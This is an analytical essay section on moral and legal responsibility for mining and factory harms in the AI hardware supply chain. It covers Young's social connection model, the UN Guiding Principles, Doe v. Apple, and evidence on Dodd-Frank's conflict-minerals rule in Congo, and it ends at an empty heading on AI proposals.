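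Critics can also object to a particular supplier, purchase or use of computing rather than to the technology as a whole. A company might drop a supplier that confiscates passports and buy the same part from another. A government might refuse to replace three-year-old servers that still work. A city might decide that an AI system for counting pedestrians isn't worth a rack of new accelerators and spend the money on a scanner for its hospital.

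## Who is responsible for harms several suppliers away?

The people who inflict a harm at a mine or factory are the first to blame for it, followed by buyers who know about it and keep paying. Other companies and users who are not to blame can still share a duty to help end the harm, and a cloud company has a greater duty than somebody buying a laptop. The law has required much less. An American appeals court has ruled that buying cobalt through a supply chain does not make technology companies liable for forced labour in the mines.

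### Why each supplier looks to the next one

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build AI systems largely from ready-made software modules that many other people have worked on. According to Cen and colleagues' summary, the engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, and so could ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Many thought someone earlier or later in the chain should answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines.

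There is some sense in this. Someone who writes image-resizing code can't foresee every use of it, and Widder and Nafus themselves criticise checklists that assume engineers can see and control a whole system. They want engineers to start instead from the relationships they have, inside and outside the supply chain. The interviews were about software, but the habit carries over easily to hardware. A programmer who rents a GPU by the hour may not know who built the server.

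*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each participant pass the blame along. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the spread of responsibility across supply chains among the conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable. This is too pessimistic for hardware. Records of bags and tags exist for much of Rwanda's coltan, but the tagging scheme ITSCI declined to share them with investigators, so some of the confusion about who is to blame results from a choice to keep records private.

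### Blame and Young's alternative

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined this problem using the example of clothing sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she calls the usual way of assigning blame the "liability model". Under this model, an agent is to blame only if its action caused the harm, it acted voluntarily and it knew enough about the situation. A good excuse, such as ignorance that was nobody's fault, reduces or removes the blame. A factory manager who locks up a migrant's passport easily fits the model.

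Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its orders to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which hired subcontractors, some of whom gave sewing to people to do at home. The factory owners near the bottom were often close to bankruptcy and could say, with some truth, that they had little choice about wages. Young calls this structural injustice. Many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and the combined result threatens whole groups with domination or deprivation while others gain.

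Iris Marion Young's "social connection model" gives a share of responsibility to everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular purchase. Convicting the thugs who beat a worker does not clear the brand that profits from the factory, or the brand's customers. The responsibility also covers practices that everyone treats as normal, such as a phone launch that requires a factory to double its staff for six weeks. It is mainly a duty to change the process in future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

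Young kept the liability model for the cases it fits. She also thought her own model would persuade more people, because those who feel accused tend to make excuses or blame others.

Young's social connection model fits overtime at Zhengzhou better than forced digging at Rubaya. Foxconn's workers are exhausted because of sales peaks, low basic pay and thin margins, though nobody set out to exhaust them. At Rubaya an armed group forces people to dig, and blaming it requires no special theory. The model is useful there mainly for explaining the responsibility of people further down the supply chain, whose purchases help make the mine worth holding.

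### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

In 2005 Young mentioned only power as a reason why some people have heavier duties than others, and left other reasons for later work. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives four reasons. Power is the ability to influence the process that produces the injustice. Privilege means benefiting from that process, which usually makes change easier to bear. Interest is a stake in ending the injustice or preserving it. Collective ability means already belonging to a group that can act, such as a union or a trade association.

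Most of these grounds apply strongly to a chip designer like NVIDIA. It could make its assemblers repay workers' recruitment fees, because they would not want to lose its orders. It has less power closer to the mine, since it has no dealings with any smelter. It benefits from cheap parts that arrive on time, so others have reason to monitor it. It can also act with competitors through the Responsible Business Alliance, whose audits it already uses, which helps because a supplier can ignore one strict customer more easily than ten.

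A cloud company has the clearest control over its own machines. It can keep a server for six years instead of four without any supplier's permission.

An AI researcher can't choose a smelter and rarely chooses a server, but she is usually well paid and hard to replace, so she can ask awkward questions with little risk. She can probably do most by acting with other researchers. If a large conference required every paper to report the card hours it used, thousands of researchers would start recording them.

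Users have the least power as shoppers, but many are also employees, students or voters. Young cites Milwaukee, whose council voted unanimously in 2003 to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A university that buys 5,000 laptops a year could write similar conditions into its contract.

Miners and factory workers have the strongest interest in better conditions, and Young argued that they share the duty to bring them about. They know the conditions best, and reforms that leave them out often fail. Young added that where organising is dangerous, they can act only with outside support. It would be cruel to expect miners under M23's rule at Rubaya to do much more than survive.

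#### Does a duty this wide bind anyone?

Critics object that when millions of people share a duty, each of them can leave it to the others. Young admitted that most people take part in many unjust processes and can't work to change them all. The four grounds help someone decide where to start, but not when she has done enough.

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the related objection that Young's reluctance to blame seems to excuse inaction for ever. Someone who has a duty to act this year and does nothing is at fault next year for that failure. Nussbaum is right, and her correction makes the duty stricter. An executive who ignored a report about passport confiscation in 2024 deserves blame in 2026, even if he had no part in starting the practice.

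The political theorist Maeve McKeown sorts injustices by the role powerful agents play in them: some nobody could prevent, some powerful agents could prevent but don't, and some they keep going because they profit. In her master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, Sharma (2025) applies these categories to AI. She classes the harm from mining as avoidable, because years of reporting have made it foreseeable, and the exploitation of labour as deliberate. She concludes that multinational companies are morally responsible for both, while ordinary individuals have a political responsibility to push for change.

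This is a better answer to the charge that nobody is bound, because it identifies who is. But Sharma's finding that power is concentrated at the downstream end of the chain is truer of some stages than others. AI companies buy most of the world's advanced chip packaging and could probably end debt bondage in those plants within a few years. They have little influence over copper mines, and they can't remove M23 from North Kivu.

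### Causing, contributing and being linked

Companies mostly use a different scheme, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. They set out three ways in which a company can be involved in a harm:

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
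|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own activities do the harm | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | It helps, encourages or pushes somebody else to do the harm | End its part, use its influence over the rest, and share in the remedy |
| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm in connection with the company's products, without the company's contribution | Use its influence to prevent the harm, with no duty to provide the remedy itself |

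The phrase "directly linked" is confusing because a company can be directly linked to an abuse without having a contract with the wrongdoer. A guide from the UN human rights office gives the example of a clothing brand whose supplier secretly passes embroidery work to child labourers. The brand is linked to the abuse however many subcontractors are in between. The guide's example of contributing to an abuse is a company that changes its order at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or price, leading the supplier to break labour standards to deliver.

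A fab that exposes its own operators to a toxic solvent causes the harm. If tantalum from Rubaya reaches its production line, the fab is only linked to the forced digging there.

A smelter causes the pollution from its own chimney. If it buys coltan that it knows, or should know, comes from M23's mines, it contributes to the group's abuses, because its money helps pay for them. A smelter that made proper checks but was deceived is probably only linked to them. The dispute over the four smelters that Global Witness accuses is largely about which of these descriptions fits, and all four deny any link to conflict.

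NVIDIA is linked to the abuses at Rubaya if suppliers make its parts with tantalum from those mines. It could contribute to abuses at a server factory, for example by demanding a sudden increase in output that the factory could meet only through illegal overtime.

Companies can also move between categories. Ruggie wrote in 2017 that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it encouraged or enabled the harm, whether it should have known, and how well it responded. A buyer that learned from Global Witness in June 2026 that smelters in its supply chain may have processed Rubaya coltan, and then did nothing, would move closer to contributing. NVIDIA did not answer Global Witness, but it may still have investigated.

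Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too little influence should try to gain more, for instance by joining other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The scheme's weakness is that companies usually classify their own involvement, and a company that calls itself merely linked to a harm owes no compensation to an injured miner.

### Does one purchase make any difference?

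Neither Young's model nor the Guiding Principles includes the claim that one customer's decision changes anything at a mine. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, examines why acts that seem to make no difference on their own trouble consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. He imagines thousands of factories whose smoke spreads so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any of them. Together they make people ill, yet each owner can say that a single molecule from his factory harms no one.

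Kagan rejects assigning each of *n* polluters 1/*n* of the damage, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that any one member's act had an effect. The same objection applies to dividing a mine's injuries among buyers by the mass of metal they bought.

Kagan's own reply relies on thresholds. Suppose a capacitor maker uses one gram of tantalum per computer and buys the metal in 50-kilogram lots, enough for 50,000 computers. Most sales change nothing, but every 50,000th sale triggers another order. A customer who doesn't know where in the count she falls has a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering it:

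(1 / 50,000) × 50,000 g = 1 g

Her expected effect is one gram, the amount in her computer. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross have made the same argument about buying factory-farmed chickens.

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this knows that her purchase has almost no chance of being the 18,001st, so its expected effect is almost zero.

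The capacitor maker might work in the same way. Say it sells a million capacitors a year, with a standard deviation of 20,000, and always buys enough tantalum for 1,080,000. It orders another lot only if sales pass that number, four standard deviations above the average. If sales follow a normal distribution, the chance that one customer tips the balance is about 6.7 in a billion:

6.7 × 10⁻⁹ × 50,000 g ≈ 0.0003 g

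That is about a three-thousandth of the tantalum in her computer. Budolfson's arithmetic is right, and it shows that settling the matter requires knowing how the supply chain works.

His conclusion depends on the customer knowing that the threshold is far away. If she has no idea where it is, it may be close, and her expected effect rises back towards one gram. Firms also adjust their spare stock. If the capacitor maker always orders 8 percent more than it sold last year, each extra sale raises the next order by 1.08 grams on average. A firm that never responds to small changes in sales is possible but would be odd over many years.

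The effect of a single computer is therefore probably between nothing and a gram, and a gram from Rubaya brought M23 about three cents. A cloud company can't use the same excuse, because if it orders 100,000 computers on top of the usual million, the chance that sales pass the threshold rises from about 1 in 30,000 to 84 percent.

Some philosophers think a purchase can matter morally even if it changes nothing. Katz argues that a buyer can contribute causally to a wrong without making a difference to it, much as the tenth person pushing a car off a cliff contributes even if five could have done it. Budolfson doubts that such a buyer is complicit, because a purchase that doesn't affect a firm's revenue doesn't benefit the wrongdoer. Young accepts that a lone shopper can't change a sweatshop, so she asks people to organise.

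### Are dangerous jobs better than the alternatives?

Some writers think that buyers of goods from dangerous workplaces bear much less responsibility for the harms there, because the jobs help the people who take them. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that a deal can be unfair and still leave both sides better off. A company does nothing wrong by never opening a factory in a poor country, so it is puzzling how opening one that pays badly could be worse, if the workers prefer it to no factory.

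Matt Zwolinski argues in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007) that a worker's choice of a job both shows her preference and exercises her autonomy. Outsiders who remove the job through a ban or boycott make her worse off by her own judgment. His argument is mainly against interfering, so it doesn't depend on the employer behaving well. It is a serious argument in the case of artisanal miners who choose to dig.

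One reply is that a better option can still be unfair. Wertheimer himself thought so and suggested comparing the terms with those of a competitive market in which neither side could take special advantage of the other. Young concedes that sweatshop workers often live better than people in the countryside they left. But she argues that where normal wages are below subsistence, the comparison is a reason to question normal market conditions. Drawing on Kant, Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie argued in 2003 that employers must respect their workers as persons, which includes providing safe conditions, paying a living wage and obeying local labour law.

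This also helps with Wertheimer's puzzle. I have no duty to hire a stranger, but if I do hire him, I must not lock the fire exit, because the relationship creates duties that didn't exist before. Defenders can answer that safer factories cost more and may employ fewer people, which Young partly accepts. How many jobs would be lost is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a struggling subcontractor and a server factory with rich customers.

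Critics also say that poverty coerces people into these jobs. Most philosophers who write about coercion would not call a job offer to a hungry man coercive, because it adds to his options. The judgment changes if whoever makes the offer took away the alternatives, as M23 did when it barred farmers from their land.

The defence that workers chose their jobs fails where they did not choose them, as with the people forced to dig at Rubaya, the indebted migrants in Malaysia and the students who assembled servers in Zhongshan. Workers also need information to make a choice, and a chip worker can't weigh a risk that her employer's suppliers keep as a trade secret.

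### What an American court decided about cobalt

In *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on buyers' links to mining injuries. The sixteen plaintiffs, who sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla, were Congolese people injured as child miners, or representatives of children who had been injured or killed. One plaintiff said that at 15 he carried sacks of rock for a subsidiary of the mining company Glencore for ten to fifteen cents a trip, and that he fell into a tunnel, broke his back and was left paralysed.

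According to the complaint, Glencore sold cobalt to a refiner, Umicore, which supplied Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, and to intermediaries that supplied Dell and Tesla. The companies had asked to have the case dismissed before anyone heard evidence, so the judges had to assume that all this was true and made no finding about what happened at the mines.

The plaintiffs relied on an anti-trafficking law that lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly benefits" from "participation in a venture" that they knew, or should have known, used forced labour. The companies replied that they were too far removed from the harm because they were only end-purchasers of cobalt, a metal that is the same whoever digs it. The judges ruled that this argument did not prevent the court from hearing the case. They found it plausible that the companies' demand for cobalt and their dealings with suppliers had contributed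 to the harm the miners suffered.

The plaintiffs still lost, because the judges held that the companies had not participated in a venture. Participating meant sharing in an enterprise, and buying a commodity was not enough by itself. The companies owned no part of their suppliers and shared none of their profits or risks. The judges contrasted them with motel owners in an earlier case who kept renting a room to a trafficker after his abuse of a young woman had become obvious, and asked him for more money.

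The plaintiffs had also argued that Apple's audit of one supplier and the companies' joint programmes on child labour showed control, but the judges disagreed. That part of the ruling helps in one way, since companies would have a reason to stop auditing if audits made them liable. But it also means that a company can know about abuse, urge its supplier to improve and keep buying without being liable under this law.

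The judges refused to consider an order against the companies for a reason similar to the no-difference objection. Other firms buy cobalt too, so it was "entirely speculative" whether pressure from five buyers would end child labour. The complaint did not state how much of the suppliers' cobalt the five companies bought. Better evidence of market share might have changed this part of the ruling, though several plaintiffs had probably stopped mining and so would not have benefited from an order covering future conduct.

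The trial court had also ruled that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged forced labour. The complaint described hunger and desperation, which raises the same question about poverty and coercion, but it also described threats to bar miners from other mines and advances that trapped them in debt. The appeals judges did not decide whether these allegations were adequate. They also left room for a claim against a company that does more than buy from its suppliers. NVIDIA's investment in its suppliers looks more like sharing a risk than an ordinary purchase does, but it doesn't extend to the mines, and nobody has tested the argument in court.

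The ruling concerns one statute and doesn't settle who is morally responsible. If the complaint is accurate, all five companies would be at least linked to the injuries under the Guiding Principles.

### The cases that followed

A long supply chain can also defeat a claim at an earlier stage. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of a suit by former child workers against cocoa importers, because they had not connected the importers to the particular farms where they had worked. The cobalt plaintiffs had at least named the mines and the companies that bought from them. Someone injured at Rubaya would struggle to show which companies bought its ore, since smugglers and smelters mix it with ore from elsewhere.

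In December 2024 Congo's government filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Apple France and Apple Retail France lawsuit* lists the French accusations as receiving the proceeds of crime, laundering, and deceiving customers with assurances that Apple's minerals were "conflict-free". Apple denied the accusations. *Paris prosecutor drops case against Apple over Congo minerals* reports that prosecutors closed the French case in February 2025 because the allegations were "not sufficiently well-founded". Congo's lawyers said they would challenge the decision. In Belgium an investigating magistrate took up the complaint in January 2025, and it was still under investigation that November, according to Reuters' *US group sues Apple over Congo conflict minerals* (2025).

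The lawyers behind the cobalt case have also changed their approach. In November 2025 their organisation, International Rights Advocates, sued Apple under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading customers about how responsibly it obtains cobalt and tantalum. The organisation lists the case as pending. MacDailyNews' *International Rights Advocates again sues Apple over Congo conflict minerals* (2025) reports that the complaint names the same three Chinese smelters that Global Witness accuses. Because the claim is about advertising, the group does not have to show that Apple took part in forced labour, which was the hardest step in the cobalt case. But even a complete win would bring the miners no compensation, since the group is asking for an order against the advertising.

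Other claimants have turned to companies nearer the harm. RAID, a British group that campaigns against corporate abuses, describes a complaint by 30 workers and residents about Congolese mines tied to CATL, the largest maker of electric car batteries (*Battery giant CATL faces complaint under German supply chain law*, 2026). In the Congolese city of Kolwezi, 27 residents are suing the mining company COMMUS and the Congolese state over pollution. The first hearing took place on 3 November 2026, and the court had not yet ruled when Ncube reported on the case in *DR Congo Residents Sue Miner Over Pollution* (2026). These residents will have to show that the pollution came from the mine, but they don't have to trace the metal to a phone or a battery.

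## Does accounting for these harms reduce them?

Accounting for harms has reduced them where a buyer could name the factory and the practice to change. After workers suffered nerve damage, Apple made a supplier stop using a solvent, and American customs officials pushed a Malaysian glove maker into repaying its migrant workers. The best-studied attempt, the US rule on conflict minerals, at first led electronics companies to stop buying from eastern Congo. Miners lost their income, and by one estimate infant deaths near the mines more than doubled. Economists disagree about whether the rule later reduced violence. Most of the proposals for AI are too new to have a record.

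### What the American rule requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that Congress passed in July 2010, applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The SEC wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed reports in 2014. A company goes through up to three steps:

1. It decides whether its products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to work or to be made.
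2. If they do, it makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", which usually means sending its suppliers a questionnaire.
3. If it has reason to believe that the metal came from Congo or a neighbouring country, it investigates the source and files a conflict minerals report, as NVIDIA does.

The law doesn't ban Congolese minerals or penalise a company for using them. Its sponsors expected customers and investors to react to what companies disclosed. Maciá (2023) points out in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* that hardly anyone had tested whether such disclosures put pressure on companies.

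Some evidence suggests that it does. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, counted how often people downloaded each company's filing. Companies whose filings were downloaded more often were more likely to move towards smelters that had passed an industry audit. This change in purchasing may not reduce harm, however, because all eight smelters in Global Witness's coltan investigation had passed the same kind of audit.

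The filings contain less information than Congress hoped. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) that 1,017 companies filed in 2023. Of those that investigated the source of their minerals, an estimated 62 percent could not determine it.

### How a disclosure duty became a boycott

Suppose a company can save an amount *s* by buying Congolese metal instead of metal from elsewhere. Tracing the metal costs *v*. Even after tracing, there is a probability *p* that somebody links the metal to an armed group, which would cost the company *L* in lost reputation. It gains from buying in Congo only if

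s > v + pL

If a company saves $20,000 a year by buying Congolese tin but tracing the tin costs $50,000, it will buy elsewhere even if the mine is clean. The company doesn't count the miner's lost income when it makes this decision.

Congo mined only a small part of the world's tin and tungsten, so *s* was small for most buyers. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how quickly they left. In April 2011, more than a year before the SEC finished its rule, two electronics industry groups whose members included Apple, Dell, Microsoft and Nokia stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, then pulled out. Some Chinese buyers stayed but paid far less.

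Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Many researchers see the ban as a response to the American law, though he may also have wanted to clear diggers off land that industrial companies claimed. Gold largely escaped the boycott because smugglers can hide it easily.

Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, wrote that the law had put between tens of thousands and 2 million miners out of work. The wide range shows how little was known. An earlier estimate put the whole artisanal workforce of the eastern provinces at about 785,000, so the top of Seay's range is implausible unless it includes people who depended on the miners.

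### Infant deaths near the mines

To measure what the lost income did to families, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, used a 2013 survey that asked Congolese mothers when their children had been born and whether any had died. They compared villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine with villages further away, before and after the law, and then made the same comparison outside the area that the boycott targeted:

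Effect = (ΔN − ΔF)inside − (ΔN − ΔF)outside

Here ΔN is the change in infant mortality near the mines and ΔF is the change further away. Subtracting ΔF removes the effects of anything that affected a whole region, such as a military offensive, and subtracting the outside difference removes the effects of anything that affected all such mines, such as world prices.

They estimated that the law raised infant deaths from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in the targeted villages. Deaths also rose near mines that no armed group had controlled, but not near gold mines. The boycott explains this pattern better than a general worsening of the war does. Mothers near the targeted mines also got fewer health goods, such as mosquito nets.

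Parker and colleagues estimate that the law would have had to prevent 116 armed clashes near a village during an infant's first year to offset the 86 extra deaths per 1,000. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in their sample lived near that many clashes.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Some tin buyers moved to Katanga, which was mostly outside the targeted area, and infant mortality fell near the mines outside that area. If the boycott itself brought those villages more trade, part of the measured gap reflects their gain rather than a loss in the east. The estimate also combines the effects of Kabila's ban, the industry boycott and the American law. It covers children born before 2013, so it describes the worst years of the boycott and can't show what the rule does today.

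### Did the rule reduce violence?

Four studies give different answers, partly because they start the clock at different times.

| Study | Years covered | Start of the law's effect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | Looting of civilians at least 143% more likely; more battles near gold mines |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | With an average number of gold mines, battles up 44% and looting up 51% |
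| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After 2014 | Conflict in mining regions down about 35% relative to other regions |
| Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence* | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | With an average number of gold mines, violent events 69% more likely; no clear effect near other mines |

Parker and Vadheim attribute the increase to how armed groups make money. A group that taxes a tin mine every week has a reason to keep the diggers alive and working. When the buyers leave, the group loses that income and can make more by robbing villages or fighting for a gold mine. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and three more years of data. They still found an increase in looting and battles, mainly where there were many gold mines.

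Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres wide. They compared mining and non-mining squares in Congo and its neighbours with those elsewhere, before and after companies began to file. In a separate test of eastern Congo, they found less conflict where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common and weak evidence of more conflict around gold mines.

Rockmore and colleagues object that Baik's data begin in 2010, when the boycott was already starting, so they include no true "before" period. In a hypothetical district with 10 attacks a year before the law, 20 during the boycott and 13 after 2014, a study starting in 2010 would find a 35 percent fall, while one starting in 2004 would find a rise. Both would be right, but only the longer comparison tests whether the district was better off with the law than without it.

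Their other objection is weaker. They point out that a new monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, began recording many more attacks in eastern Congo after 2017. That would make violence there look worse in Baik's later years, so it can't explain the fall Baik found.

Rockmore's results for tin and tantalum areas are also less clear than the summary suggests. One test sorted territories by their number of tin and tantalum mines. According to the text, there was more violence in the affected territories with the fewest and the most of these mines, but the figures in the table are negative, which would mean less violence. If the table is right, the result of this test agrees with the findings of Baik and colleagues.

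GAO reached the same conclusions as Rockmore and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent. They use the same data, years and methods, and Rockmore and his co-authors work for the US government. After the SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, GAO made adjustments that it said didn't materially change the results.

The studies agree most that fighting became more likely around gold mines after 2010. Nobody has shown that the rule made eastern Congo safer than it would otherwise have been. GAO's experts doubted that the rule could have done so alone, since corruption, poverty and Congo's rivalry with its neighbours also drive the war.

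#### Did critics exaggerate the damage?

Koch and Kinsbergen (2018), in *Exaggerating unintended effects?*, argue that accounts of the damage kept circulating after conditions had changed and overstated the boycott's length and reach. The Enough Project, which had lobbied for the law, cites their study favourably and adds that inspection teams had approved 495 Congolese mines as conflict-free by December 2017.

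It also cites Eric Kajemba, a civil society leader in South Kivu. In 2014 he signed an open letter criticising the law's damaging effects. Three years later he joined a coalition that asked the SEC not to suspend it, warning that conflict minerals would flood back into the supply chain. His change of mind makes sense if most of the harm came from the sudden withdrawal of buyers. Once companies had paid for a tracing system, abolishing the rule could cause a second disruption.

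This rebuttal limits how far the infant mortality estimate applies to later years. It doesn't refute the estimate, which covers the period when the boycott was in force.

### The rule's present standing

The rule still exists in a weaker form. A federal appeals court held that the government could not make companies describe their products as not "conflict free", because that violated their freedom of speech. In April 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the third step, the investigation and report. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* confirms that this is still the case and that companies must complete the earlier steps. Stoop and colleagues write in their summary that President Trump suspended the law in 2017, but he never signed the draft order that leaked that year.

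In January 2026, a House committee voted 30 to 24 to approve a bill to repeal it, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026). The committee sent its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), to the full House in March, but the House had not voted on it by June.

That month the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked Trump to end, revise or waive the requirement himself. They argued that it drives American companies out of Central Africa and leaves the minerals to China, creating an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. The term "Africa-free" came from Rwanda's mining minister, whose country had an interest in selling more minerals. They also said compliance took $709 million and six million hours of staff time, but that estimate dates from 2015, so it mostly reflects start-up costs.

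In allAfrica's *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026), Global Witness makes the opposite complaint, that the rule is too weak to hold companies near the end of the supply chain to account. It also warns that demand from data centres could raise the price of tantalum and make Rubaya more valuable to whoever controls it. Research on African mines and mineral prices gives that warning some support.

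Repealing the rule might not bring buyers back. Companies that fear news stories linking them to M23 will still fear them if they no longer have to file, and Apple has gone much further than the rule requires.

### Apple's order and the case for staying

In 2024, as M23 advanced, Apple told its suppliers that their smelters and refiners must stop buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda. It said it was no longer confident that auditors and certification schemes could do the necessary checks. Its doubt was reasonable, since smugglers had obtained genuine tags for coltan from Rubaya.

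The order did not leave M23 short of buyers. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose in 2024. They might have risen more without Apple's order, but one customer has limited power over a metal that many industries buy. A smelter could also keep buying Rwandan ore for other customers and send Apple's suppliers metal from a separate batch, or falsely claim to do so.

Leaving can harm people who have nothing to do with M23. Apple's order covers all of both countries, including Bisie, a Congolese mine that produces around 6 percent of the world's tin. M23's advance shut the mine for a few weeks in 2025, but the group never ran it. The order also covers approved hand-dug mines hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, whose diggers could lose their work, as Congolese miners did in 2011.

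The OECD publishes the guidance that most of the industry follows on this choice. Its advice depends on the abuse:

- If there is a reasonable risk that a supplier is buying from people who commit torture, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour or war crimes, the buyer should suspend or end the relationship immediately. The same applies if the supplier's trade supports a rebel group.
- If soldiers or police are illegally taxing the trade, the buyer should agree a plan with the supplier. It can keep buying, or pause, while the supplier carries out the plan. If there is no significant improvement within six months, it should suspend or end the relationship.
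- For bribery, false statements of origin and unpaid taxes, the buyer should press for measurable progress in a reasonable time and leave if that fails.

Under this guidance, a buyer should not have kept buying from Rubaya after April 2024. Buyers also have good reason to stop buying from Rwandan coltan exporters, because Global Witness accuses at least five of the seven largest of buying coltan from Rubaya, and a buyer can't tell their ore apart. The guidance gives much less support for leaving Bisie, or Congolese mines where the main problem is a corrupt official.

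Apple's order therefore looks right for coltan from Rwanda but too broad for the rest. It would be better to drop particular exporters and keep buying from mines that independent inspectors can still reach. That costs more than leaving both countries, and the same cost difference led to the 2011 boycott.

### Laws in Europe and the ban on Uyghur forced labour

The EU tried to avoid the American mistake of singling out Congo. Since 2021 its conflict minerals regulation has required importers of the four metals to follow the OECD guidance wherever their supplies come from. It covers only ore and metal imported above certain yearly weights, so a company that imports finished servers has no duty under it. Rwanda's coltan goes mainly to smelters in Asia, and much of the tantalum then enters Europe inside products. Researchers have studied the regulation far less than the American rule and have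 not isolated its effect on mines.

A broader EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, requires large companies to look for and deal with abuses among their suppliers. Lawmakers cut it back before it took effect, and it will now apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU, which should include Apple and Microsoft.

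The revised directive no longer contains an EU-wide right to sue, so an injured miner would have to rely on national law. It doesn't cover how customers dispose of machines, so other laws, such as those that implement the Basel Convention, still govern e-waste. A separate EU ban on selling goods made with forced labour starts in December 2027.

The US ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour is stricter than any disclosure rule. Since June 2022, customs officers have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. By mid-2025 they had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth roughly $3.7 billion and refused entry to most of them. Electronics, including solar panels, made up the largest share by value.

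These figures measure enforcement, not the lives of Uyghur workers. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found that some large solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains for the American market and still used Xinjiang material elsewhere. The ban probably reduced Americans' purchases of such goods more than it reduced forced labour. It is also harder to apply to people whom the Chinese government moves to factories in other provinces, because the presumption covers those factories only if American officials have listed them.

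### Where pressure changed a factory

The clearest successes involve a particular factory and a demand that somebody could check. In 2009 and 2010, workers at a Wintek factory in Suzhou, in eastern China, cleaned touchscreens for Apple with n-hexane, a solvent that dries faster than alcohol and damages nerves. Apple confirmed that 137 of them had fallen ill, and told Wintek to stop using the solvent and repair its ventilation. In 2014, after a campaign by China Labor Watch and Green America, Apple banned n-hexane and benzene from final assembly at all its suppliers.

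Change was relatively easy in this case because doctors could identify the cause, a cheap alternative existed, and the factory couldn't afford to lose Apple as a customer. Inspectors could also check for the solvent by looking at the containers and testing the air.

Chip factories are a more mixed example. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, paid for a study in the 1980s after workers at one of its plants worried about miscarriages. The study found an excess of miscarriages, and larger studies of IBM and other companies had similar results in 1992. American chip-makers then replaced the glycol ethers in their photoresists during the 1990s, but three of these solvents were still on the product lists of Korean chip workplaces in 2015. Pressure changed practice where the studies took place, but the change took much longer to reach workers elsewhere.

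Trade sanctions have worked against debt bondage. In July 2020 American customs officers blocked imports from subsidiaries of Top Glove, a Malaysian maker of rubber gloves, because of evidence of forced labour. The company repaid its migrant workers more than $30 million in recruitment fees, and the officers lifted the ban in September 2021. Top Glove's workers came from many of the same countries as the migrant workers in Malaysia's electronics factories and owed the same kind of debt.

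Public buyers have achieved something similar in electronics. Electronics Watch, which monitors factories for universities, cities and other public bodies, took up the case of migrants from Myanmar at Cal-Comp, a Thai manufacturer of computer parts. The group says Cal-Comp agreed to reimburse roughly 10,000 workers for recruitment fees. Apple reports that its suppliers have repaid more than $30 million since 2008. These payments are better evidence than a passed audit, because workers can confirm whether they received the money.

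### Proposals aimed at AI

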